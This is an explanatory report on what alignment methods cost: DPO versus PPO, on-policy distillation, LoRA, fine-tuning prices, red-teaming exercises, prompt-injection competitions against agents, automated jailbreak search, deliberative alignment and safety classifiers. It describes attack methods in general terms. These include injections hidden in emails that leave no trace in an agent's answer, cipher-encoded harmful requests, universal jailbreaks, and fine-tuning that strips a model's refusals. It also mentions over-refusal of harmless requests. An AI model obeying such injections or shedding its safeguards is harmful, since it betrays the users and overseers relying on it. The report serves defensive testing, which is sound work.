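PPO on a 7B model needs four H100s, which cost $192 a day at $2 per GPU-hour, so memory alone doesn't make it unaffordable for a start-up. At 70B, PPO takes at least four full servers (32 GPUs), a fast network between them and someone who knows how to keep such a system running. LoRA reduces the hardware needed for the same model to two GPUs in one machine, which matters a great deal to a small buyer who can't get 32 at once.

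LoRA needs less memory, so training can run on a smaller machine, but it saves much less on GPU-hours. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning does three large multiplications for each weight matrix, one to produce an output and two to work out corrections, and LoRA avoids most of the third.

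### DPO and PPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an Ai2 model with supervised fine-tuning only, and trained it with both algorithms on five preference datasets. They used at most 60,908 comparisons from each dataset and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. Before preference training, the model scored 56.8 overall and 91.8 on safety.

| Preference data | DPO, overall | PPO, overall | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
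|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. It did better on programming (by 2.9 points) and reasoning (1.3) but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). Its average gain of 2.3 points on safety is misleading, since it comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on that dataset made both models much less safe than the one they started from, though the drop was smaller with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse than DPO on safety.

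PPO's small overall gain over DPO took at least nine times as much computing. PPO ran for three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours on 128 or 256 chips. Generating rollouts took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Processing more prompts at once cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's score on the same data. The paper also gives two scores for the slower PPO setup, 62.2 and 61.7, so differences of half a point may be partly chance.

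The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on 14 datasets, the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with a few thousand dollars would have gotten better results by using DPO on UltraFeedback, which is free, than by paying for PPO on almost any of the other datasets.

Xu and colleagues found a much bigger advantage for PPO on a safety task. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, then trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset with helpfulness and safety labels for each answer. They scored the results using automatic scoring models. The helpfulness scores are relative to a model that the dataset's creators released, so a negative score means less helpful than that model.

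| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
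| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

DPO did badly at first because the answers in the dataset were unlike those the model would have written. Fine-tuning the model on the safe answers reduced this mismatch, and filtering removed comparisons that taught the model little about safety. With these changes, DPO could make the model safe, but only by making it less helpful. PPO did well on both safety and helpfulness without any of these changes.

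Repeating DPO on fresh answers brings back some of the work DPO was meant to avoid, since the developer has to generate rollouts and, in this experiment, label them with a reward model. These steps don't have to run at the same time as training, though, so the memory requirement stays close to that of ordinary DPO. A small team with two GPUs could do it, though slowly.

DPO failed on hard programming problems in an experiment by Xu and colleagues. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect solutions from programming contests. The DPO version often wrote meaningless code and solved none of the test problems, while the PPO version solved 22.4% and the starting model 15.2%. Developers can check code automatically, so they now use RLVR for this kind of task, and the result is weak evidence about alignment.

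PPO also needed careful setup. On a second programming test, training with a basic version lowered the starting model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%. A team without PPO experience might have stopped at the basic version and concluded that the method didn't work, or spent many times the cost of the final run finding better settings.

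Both comparisons date from 2024 and use models that are now very old. The Olmo 3 results from late 2025 suggest that online reinforcement learning still helps a model handle instructions unlike those in its training data, since the Think model's score on such instructions doubled after DPO had finished. But this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the reinforcement learning used different prompts and far more compute than DPO. Ai2 kept DPO as a cheap middle step before reinforcement learning, not as an alternative to it. A smaller developer can do the same, but skip the reinforcement learning if the DPO model already does well enough on prompts it hasn't trained on.

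### Distillation on the student's own answers

Ordinary distillation gives the student model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which the teacher model may never make. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The student writes a rollout and records the probability it gave to each token.
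2. The teacher processes the same text once, without writing anything, and returns the probability it would have given to each token.
3. The penalty for a token is log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability).
4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with a high penalty less probable.

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is 2.3. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the penalty is slightly below zero, so the token becomes a little more probable. The average penalty over the student's rollouts is the KL distance from the student to the teacher, so the method is close to RLHF with the teacher as the reference model and no separate reward.

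In one example, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but barely penalized the wrong final answer, which followed from that reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole answer a single bad score.

This more detailed feedback saves a lot of computing. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the distillation would cost $3,600, compared with about $36,000 for the reinforcement learning.

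Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment and raised a model's score from 60% to 70%. It estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed 9 times as much computing if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. The lab extrapolated these estimates from a run on 400,000 prompts to one on about 2 million, which no one carried out.

Thinking Machines Lab's most striking figure, a saving of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning, leaves out the training of the teacher model. The lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in about 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and could learn from shorter answers and smaller batches. The saving therefore applies only to developers who can download a suitable teacher instead of training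 one first. The lab sells a fine-tuning service that supports the method, so it has an interest in these results, although it has published the code needed to repeat them.

By 2026, large developers had adopted the technique. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest open model. The technique also works on a much smaller scale. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a single server with eight Nvidia B200s was enough to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly without losing accuracy. The teacher was a version of the same model and provided the only reward.

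The developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which in practice usually means using an open-weight model whose licence permits this. In the simplest version of the method, both models must also divide text into the same tokens. The student must sometimes write the answers the teacher prefers, because the teacher can only score what the student produces. Thinking Machines Lab therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers before switching to training on the student's own.

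*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of the research paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), describes token-by-token scoring as surprisingly brittle when answers are long, so the savings measured on mathematics problems may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

The biggest limit for alignment is that the student learns the teacher's behaviour, including its faults. Thinking Machines Lab calls the penalty "unhackable" because a low penalty always means the teacher would probably have written something similar, but that only helps if the teacher behaves well. A start-up that wants its model to follow unusual rules on medical advice has no teacher to copy unless it trains one or gives an existing model detailed instructions.

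### How far LoRA can replace full training

*LoRA Without Regret* tested adapters of many sizes on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning. It fell behind when a dataset contained more information than the adapter could hold, and in some cases when the batches were large. To match full fine-tuning, the adapters had to be applied to all the model's layers, whereas much earlier work had applied them only to the attention layers.

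In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full training even at rank 1, the smallest possible size. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the model has to absorb, since each rollout ends in a single score and so provides roughly one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, or roughly 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has around 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that much information.

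All of those reinforcement learning tests used mathematics problems with known answers. The same argument should apply to a reward model's scores, but the experiments didn't test refusals, honesty or tone. They did find that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a developer who copies a published recipe for full fine-tuning can multiply its learning rate by ten and skip most of the search. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to repeat the results with free software.

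### What fine-tuning services charge

A developer that doesn't want to manage GPUs can pay by the token. Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's service, trains only LoRA adapters, so many customers can share one copy of a model. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed these rates per million tokens:

| Model | Reading | Writing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
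| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $0.45 | $1.335 | $1.177 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 |

If a developer has 10,000 preference pairs, and each answer with its prompt is 1,000 tokens long, one pass of DPO processes 20 million tokens. That costs about $9 on the 8B model and $640 on Kimi, plus a smaller charge for the reference model's probabilities. The labels would cost $50,000 at $5 each.

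Reinforcement learning costs more but is still cheap for a small model. Generating eight 1,000-token answers to each of 10,000 prompts and training on them would cost about $83 on the 8B model. With 10,000-token answers, which reasoning models often produce, the cost would be about $830. These prices are for one successful run, and the development multiplier applies here too.

Renting a GPU can be cheaper still. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) estimates that LoRA training for an 8B model costs about $0.09 per million tokens on a rented A100, roughly a fifth of Tinker's rate. Huynh's employer rents out GPUs, and the estimate assumes that the GPU is always busy. Huynh suggests that renting becomes the better choice at 40–50% use, although these two prices alone imply a break-even point of around 21%. A small team running occasional experiments may well use the GPU less than that. Tinker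 also raised its prices in July 2026, by about 50% for reading and writing and about 10% for training, which affects reinforcement learning most.

OpenAI is leaving this market. In May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that hadn't used its fine-tuning service before, and in July it excluded customers who hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. Its price list, *Flagship models*, still shows $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini, but OpenAI plans to retire both models. Its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives a price of $100 an hour for o4-mini, which is no longer on the November price list.

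Open-weight services also withdraw models. Tinker had retired all its launch models by June 2026. Its customers can download their adapters and run them elsewhere if they can still get the base model.

### How long the training lasts

Most smaller developers start with a model that someone else has already aligned, so they need to know whether their own training will undo that alignment. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the lab's internal documents and measuring how much the model knew about them and how well it followed instructions.

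| Training | Knowledge of documents | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone nearly halved the instruction-following score, though nothing in them told the model to ignore instructions. Mixing in chat examples prevented most of the damage, but no mixture prevented all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still forgot some of its earlier training. Even fine-tuning a model on its own answers made it worse at following instructions.

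The repair used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The damaged model answered general chat prompts, and the original scored each token of the answers. This restored most of the lost behaviour without any loss of knowledge. At Tinker's November prices, 100 steps with 256 answers per step, each 1,000 tokens long, would cost about $30. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model always has a suitable teacher, because it can keep the original.

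The experiment measured instruction-following, not safety, but refusals can be at least as fragile. Safety training often changes mainly the first few words of an answer. A model learns to open with a refusal but gets little practice at stopping once it has started to comply, so later training that changes those opening words can undo much of the protection. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Ordinary, harmless training data can weaken them too, though usually by less.

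The choice of training algorithm may help somewhat to preserve a model's safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab cites 2025 research that found models forget less when they train on their own rollouts than when they imitate fixed examples. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses fixed examples, is the cheapest and most common way to adapt a model, but it is therefore also the riskiest for the model's existing safeguards.

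On-policy distillation could probably restore refusals as it did instruction-following, but only if the prompts include requests that the original model would refuse. General chat prompts contain few of these. A developer who tried the $30 repair without adding such requests might restore the model's politeness and instruction-following but leave its refusals as weak as before.

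## Red-teaming records and trials: paid testers and automated attacks

A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model can weaken its refusals without noticing, so the model has to be tested again before release. Developers often publish how many people took part in a red-teaming exercise and what the testers found, but rarely what it cost. Attack success rates depend on the model, the goals and who decides what counts as a success, so figures from different exercises are only roughly comparable.

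### The work in a red-teaming exercise

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a campaign with outside testers. The company first decides which risks matter and recruits people who understand them. It then chooses whether to test an early version of the model, which shows what the model can do without safeguards, or a late version, which is closer to what users will get. Next it writes instructions and gives the testers an interface for recording their findings. Finally it sorts the findings, which includes deciding whether each one breaks an existing rule or requires a new rule.

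The attempts are slow, tiring work. Claru, a data vendor, advertises for part-time testers who work three to five sessions a week, each lasting three or four hours. They log every test, including the failures, and review the main findings with the safety team once a week.

Judging the results takes more people. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations in which crowdworkers had attacked Anthropic's models. Agreement beyond chance between the attacker and the reviewers, measured by kappa, was only 0.32 when they rated success on a five-point scale, and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. A developer who relies on one person's verdict will therefore get many borderline cases wrong.

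Turning failures into training data can be cheap. Anthropic's testers saw two possible answers at each turn and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch bad behaviour and also produced preference data. Running DPO on those pairs costs very little for a small model. Retesting costs far more because people have to attack the new model again.

OpenAI makes later rounds of testing cheaper by turning testers' prompts into automated tests. For its image generator, DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to write many more test prompts based on the ones people had found. Ahmad and colleagues still call this form of red-teaming resource-intensive and say that organisations with less money may not be able to do it at scale.

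### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's 2022 exercise has the most complete record of pay. Almost all of the 324 crowdworkers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and the rest earned $20 an hour. They produced 38,961 attacks, which implies total pay of roughly $58,000 to $74,000. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each success cost around $5. These estimates leave out the reviewers and Anthropic's staff. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, and some of them repeated one idea with small changes because the pay rewarded speed.

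Meta used more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, to red-team *Llama 2* (2023). It didn't publish what they were paid, but it reported how quickly they found problems. At first, each tester got the 7-billion-parameter model to break the rules 1.8 times an hour. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate fell to 0.45. The time needed to find one violation therefore rose from 33 minutes to more than two hours, so each violation becomes more expensive to find as the model gets safer.

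A more recent OpenAI experiment, *IH-Challenge* (2026), found a similar increase. It asked 127 paid workers to make a small model ignore instructions that should have taken priority over theirs. On top of base pay, OpenAI put $30 into a pot for each worker assigned to a task, and the workers who succeeded shared the pot. Hard tasks therefore paid more per success, and nobody gained by helping a rival. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model but only 11.7% after OpenAI had trained it to resist, so the bonus per success rose from about $83 to $256.

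The records for larger models list people and dates but no wages. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and worked on that model from early March to late June 2024. Small models can get much less testing. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes two weeks of testing by Microsoft's in-house red team, a resource that a start-up with a model of that size does not have. The team found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training.

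By 2026 the leading developers were using both human testers and large amounts of computing to attack their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms tested the model and its safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours, counted in A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give many kinds of forbidden help. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, that search would cost over $700,000, more than twice as much as all the final post-training runs for Olmo 3. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes retesting with jailbreaks found in earlier periods, followed by new rounds of automated attacks.

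### The price of 400 hours

Ten testers working for a week provide 400 hours. Mercor's *AI Cybersecurity Engineer*, a 2026 advertisement for a red-team specialist, offers $50 an hour. At the mark-up estimated earlier, a client would pay about $75 an hour.

Specialist rates are harder to establish. Orbyt Jobs estimates that the average AI red-teamer in the United States earns $188,000 a year, or about $90 an hour. *10 Best AI Red Teaming Jobs in 2026 (and What They Pay)*, from the job-advice blog The Interview Guys, puts contractors at $100 to $200 an hour. The table uses $150 for security and, for biology, the $180 median that Handshake AI offers for medicine and nursing. The last two columns use the discovery rates from Llama 2, which may not hold for specialists, so all of these costs are estimates.

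| Tester | Worker's hourly rate | Client's hourly cost | 400 hours | Per finding, early (1.8 an hour) | Per finding, late (0.45 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $50 | $75 | $30,000 | $42 | $167 |
| Security | $150 | $225 | $90,000 | $125 | $500 |
| Biology | $180 | $270 | $108,000 | $150 | $600 |

The general exercise costs exactly the amount set aside for testing in the invented budget at the start. At the later rate, it would produce 180 findings. If three reviewers spend ten minutes each on every finding, judging them adds 90 hours, or $6,750. A second full round after retraining would cost another $30,000, which is more than the computing cost of the smaller project in that budget.

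A developer that hires testers directly pays a third less but may struggle to find specialists. Teal's *AI Red Teamer, CBRNE*, a job advertisement for testing related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, lists a security clearance or experience in bomb disposal, arms control or biosecurity as preferred qualifications.

### Public competitions

Competitions produce findings for far less money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest one, which the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated jobs such as shopping or handling medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up that covered only prompt injections hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email. Attacks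 in the follow-up usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer.

| | Spring 2025 | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.80 | $4.60 |
| Prize money per participant | $86 | $86 |

The prizes don't cover the platform, computing or judging. They also fall far short of paying for the participants' time, since $86 buys less than two hours at $50 an hour. People enter for the challenge, the ranking and a small chance of a large prize, so a developer that pays ordinary wages can't expect to match these prices.

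The average also hides large differences between models. In the follow-up, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt cost the same share of the prize money, a success would cost about $1.70 against Gemini and $29 against Claude.

Turnout is also uncertain. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which only 217 of the 504 people who registered took part. Nearly all of the participants solved the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one. An unknown company offering a small prize might attract testers who find only the easy failures.

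Sponsors get new attacks on their own models, which they can use for training. The spring competition included several then unreleased models. Its sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. After the follow-up, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while AISI and its US counterpart received everything.

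Newer companies can also fund red-teaming. Reflection, the start-up behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), commissioned automated tests from Gray Swan and co-sponsored a public bounty. But Reflection trains its own models and buys data from Mercor, so its budget is not typical of a small developer. A smaller version of OpenAI's bonus scheme may be more realistic. Bonuses of $30 each for 17 testers would total $510 per task, so 20 tasks would cost $10,200 plus base pay. OpenAI has also offered $25,000 for a first universal jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

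### Automated attackers and human testers

Automated attackers now beat people on at least some standard tasks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model at OpenAI. The attacker received rewards for making a target model misbehave, and the target received rewards for resisting and completing its original task, so each faced a stronger opponent as the other improved. On scenarios from Gray Swan's follow-up competition, GPT-Red succeeded substantially more often than the human participants had.

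Training it took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues give no dollar figure, but Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for a trillion-parameter model cost $2.6 million, so a smaller developer couldn't realistically copy the method.

A small developer may not need to pay human testers. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack for each scenario, and better when it could try attacks on the target first. If a model made 20 attempts at each of 1,000 scenarios and wrote 5,000 tokens per attempt, it would write 100 million tokens. At the prices used earlier for AI labels, that would cost $200 with the cheap model and $2,500 with the expensive one. The developer would still have to write the scenarios and check the judge's verdicts, and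 a commercial model might refuse to play the attacker. For companies that would rather buy the service, Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives a starting price of $25,000 for basic automated testing.

Evidence from ordinary users also favours automation, though less clearly. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attempts at a set of challenges succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attempts, and they may already have been more skilled. Successful manual attempts were typically about five times faster, and people sometimes did better on tasks that needed a creative idea.

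Success per attempt is a poor basis for comparing costs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that an automated attacker may make thousands of attempts for the price of one human attempt. Automation can therefore be better value even with a low success rate. Cost per distinct failure would be more useful, but someone would have to decide which failures count as the same.

People may still find a wider variety of attacks than automated methods do. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), automated methods haven't produced some of the approaches that people discovered, and those approaches often work on many models. Wallace and colleagues likewise caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries. Their early attackers, which trained against a single target, often settled on a narrow set of attacks, and training against many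 targets reduced the problem. A start-up that trains an attacker only against its own model could easily have the same problem.

But crowdsourced attacks also tend to follow templates and add little coverage, according to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of the field. Only the few testers who have new ideas are worth paying, and a developer can use automation to test variations on what they find.

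Automated searches can miss jailbreaks, as they did with GPT-5.6. After OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours of searching and its work with private testers, AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. AISI had an advantage over real attackers because it could see the exact policy wording and the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

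### Free test sets and what they miss

Free test sets are good enough that large companies use them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests, and AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test, mainly for catastrophic risks. To test ordinary chat, developers can download Anthropic's 38,961 attacks or the red-team prompts released with *Safe RLHF* (2023).

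Gray Swan has published the software for its follow-up competition, so anyone can use its 41 scenarios to test new attacks on any model. It released only 95 of the successful attacks, all on the open-weight model Qwen, but offers to test models against its full set of 2,679 on request. If each attack takes 10,000 input tokens, the input for the full set would cost about $13 at the cheap model's price.

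Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier test sets for agents. None covered coding agents or checked whether an attack stayed hidden from the user, and only two covered agents that operate a computer through its screen. Gray Swan's scenarios cover all three, but the agent acts for only one turn, so they don't test how a model behaves over hours of work or against an attacker who adapts to its replies.

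Fixed test sets also go out of date. OpenAI reran the human attacks from the follow-up competition on GPT-5.6, and none of them worked. By then OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on large numbers of prompt injections, so the result is weak evidence of whether a new human attack would succeed. A smaller developer may still learn a lot from old attacks, because its model has probably had much less of this training.

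Language coverage is a more ordinary problem. An English test set would not have caught Gnani's model answering Indian-language questions in English. IndicSafe covers South Asian languages, but a developer working in a language without such a test has to translate one and find speakers to judge the answers.

Free tests are weakest on dangerous expertise. Anthropic's crowdworkers asked its models for weapons and drug recipes in 2022, but Ganguli and colleagues couldn't be sure anyone involved knew whether the answers would work. Publishing expert tests with correct answers would help the people the tests are meant to stop, so many will probably stay private. Some of the materials are also expensive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one testing company would have to spend $50,000 to $100,000 on each unpublished software flaw it needed for a harder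 cybersecurity test.

Few developers test directly whether a model helps people do dangerous things. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta gave 62 employees hacking challenges, first with only a search engine and then with Llama 3 405B as well. The participants spent just 124 hours in total, but 31 of them were offensive security experts, and few start-ups employ that many. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial of whether its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's trial gave two groups of eight to ten people up to two days each, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. At the rates in the table, the participants' time would cost $19,000 to $24,000 if they were generalists, or $69,000 to $86,000 if they were biologists.

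### Who can share the cost

Testing is arguably the hardest cost to reduce. Many developers can use the same labels or training recipe, but each new version of a model needs another test, and failures cost more to find as the easy ones disappear. Testing also requires experts in weapons or hacking, whose fees won't fall just because GPUs get cheaper.

The case is weaker for developers who adapt open-weight models. In the spring 2025 competition, attacks on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same family tended to share weaknesses. Most agents failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. A start-up can therefore find many of its model's general faults with attacks that someone else paid for. It also has less reason to repeat expert tests for dangerous knowledge if the original developer did them well, unless its own training adds such knowledge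 or weakens the model's refusals.

Outside bodies do some of the expert work, but the published examples mostly involve leading models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes specialist biology tests for which OpenAI switched off its content filters, and AISI ran several rounds of tests on the same model. These examples don't show how much help a small developer could get by asking. Testers are also short of capacity. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model, through a connection that is shared with other testers and has strict usage limits. They are unlikely to give first priority to a developer whose model poses no unusual danger.

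Outside testers also usually won't know a product's own rules, so the start-up whose legal assistant invents court cases has to write its own scenarios to test for that fault. A lawyer paid $141 an hour who can write and check two scenarios an hour would produce 100 for about $7,000. The start-up could then rerun them after every update for little more than the price of the tokens.

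## Developers' technical reports: methods that still need a large budget

Leading developers also use safety methods that they first described in their own papers and system cards (safety reports published with new models). These documents explain how a method works and sometimes how much it adds to the cost of running a model, but they almost never give its total cost in dollars. A method doesn't need a large budget just because a large company introduced it. The best test is whether anyone has built a cheaper version, and what it does less well than the original.

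### Teaching a model to apply written rules

In ordinary preference training, a model has to infer the rules behind the labels from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to a model that reasons before it answers.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model sensitive prompts together with the text of the relevant safety policy. The model reasons about the policy and answers.
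3. A reward model that can read the policy filters out the bad answers. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers that are left, so the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model then improves the reasoning.

In OpenAI's example, a user used a simple cipher to ask how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. The model, o1, decoded the message, recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

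Nobody has to write or label the answers. The training is a fixed cost for each model, though OpenAI doesn't say how much, while the reasoning adds tokens every time someone uses the model. OpenAI has since extended the approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on a large, varied set of examples of how its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, applies in real situations.

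In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a public version with only 1,000 examples. They collected about 41,000 different harmful requests from existing datasets and wrote policies for eight categories, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the matching policy, and it generated reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then graded the results, and the researchers kept only examples with full marks for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. They fine-tuned small open-weight reasoning models on these examples. The table shows average scores on four safety tests and five reasoning tests.

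| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |

Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight A5000s, an older and cheaper Nvidia chip. Even at the H100 price of $2 an hour per chip, the training would cost $12. If each of the 41,000 answers was 2,000 tokens long, generating them would cost about $160 at the price used earlier for the cheap model. Grading them would cost extra.

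A model can score well on the safety tests mostly by refusing requests. OpenAI tested o1 for unnecessary refusals too, and reported that it both refused harmless requests and answered harmful ones less often than other leading models. Wang and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, but that stage needn't be expensive. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports safety runs using reinforcement learning with LoRA that took about five GPU-hours for an 8B model and six for a 14B one.

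A start-up can therefore afford the training. The harder work is writing good policies for its own product, which may take lawyers or doctors, and checking that the model applies them to requests unlike the training examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model, so good examples may not be enough to make a model safe.

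### Fresh human data for every checkpoint

It is still expensive to buy new human comparisons for each checkpoint (a saved version of the model during training), as Meta did for Llama 2. Lambert said on Interconnects that developers added more rounds after InstructGPT because they had more incentive to keep improving their models.

The cost of human comparisons grows with the number of rounds and new models, but not with the number of users. Six rounds of 10,000 comparisons would cost $300,000 at $5 each. An AI judge could label the same 60,000 pairs for about $600 at a cent each, and the developer would still be training on its own model's latest answers. But each later round would start from a model that had learned the judge's mistakes, so the developer would need to have people check a small sample between rounds.

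It isn't clear how much the largest developers still rely on human comparisons. Lambert guesses that they still use some but rely much more on synthetic data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, confirms that the company still pays crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models, but doesn't give the number of workers.

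### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer can also add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic explained how to train classifiers mostly on synthetic data. They wrote a list of what to block, such as advice on obtaining restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as school chemistry. They had a model without safety training write requests and answers for each category, then translated and rephrased these and added known jailbreaking tricks.

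Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop a harmful one partway through.

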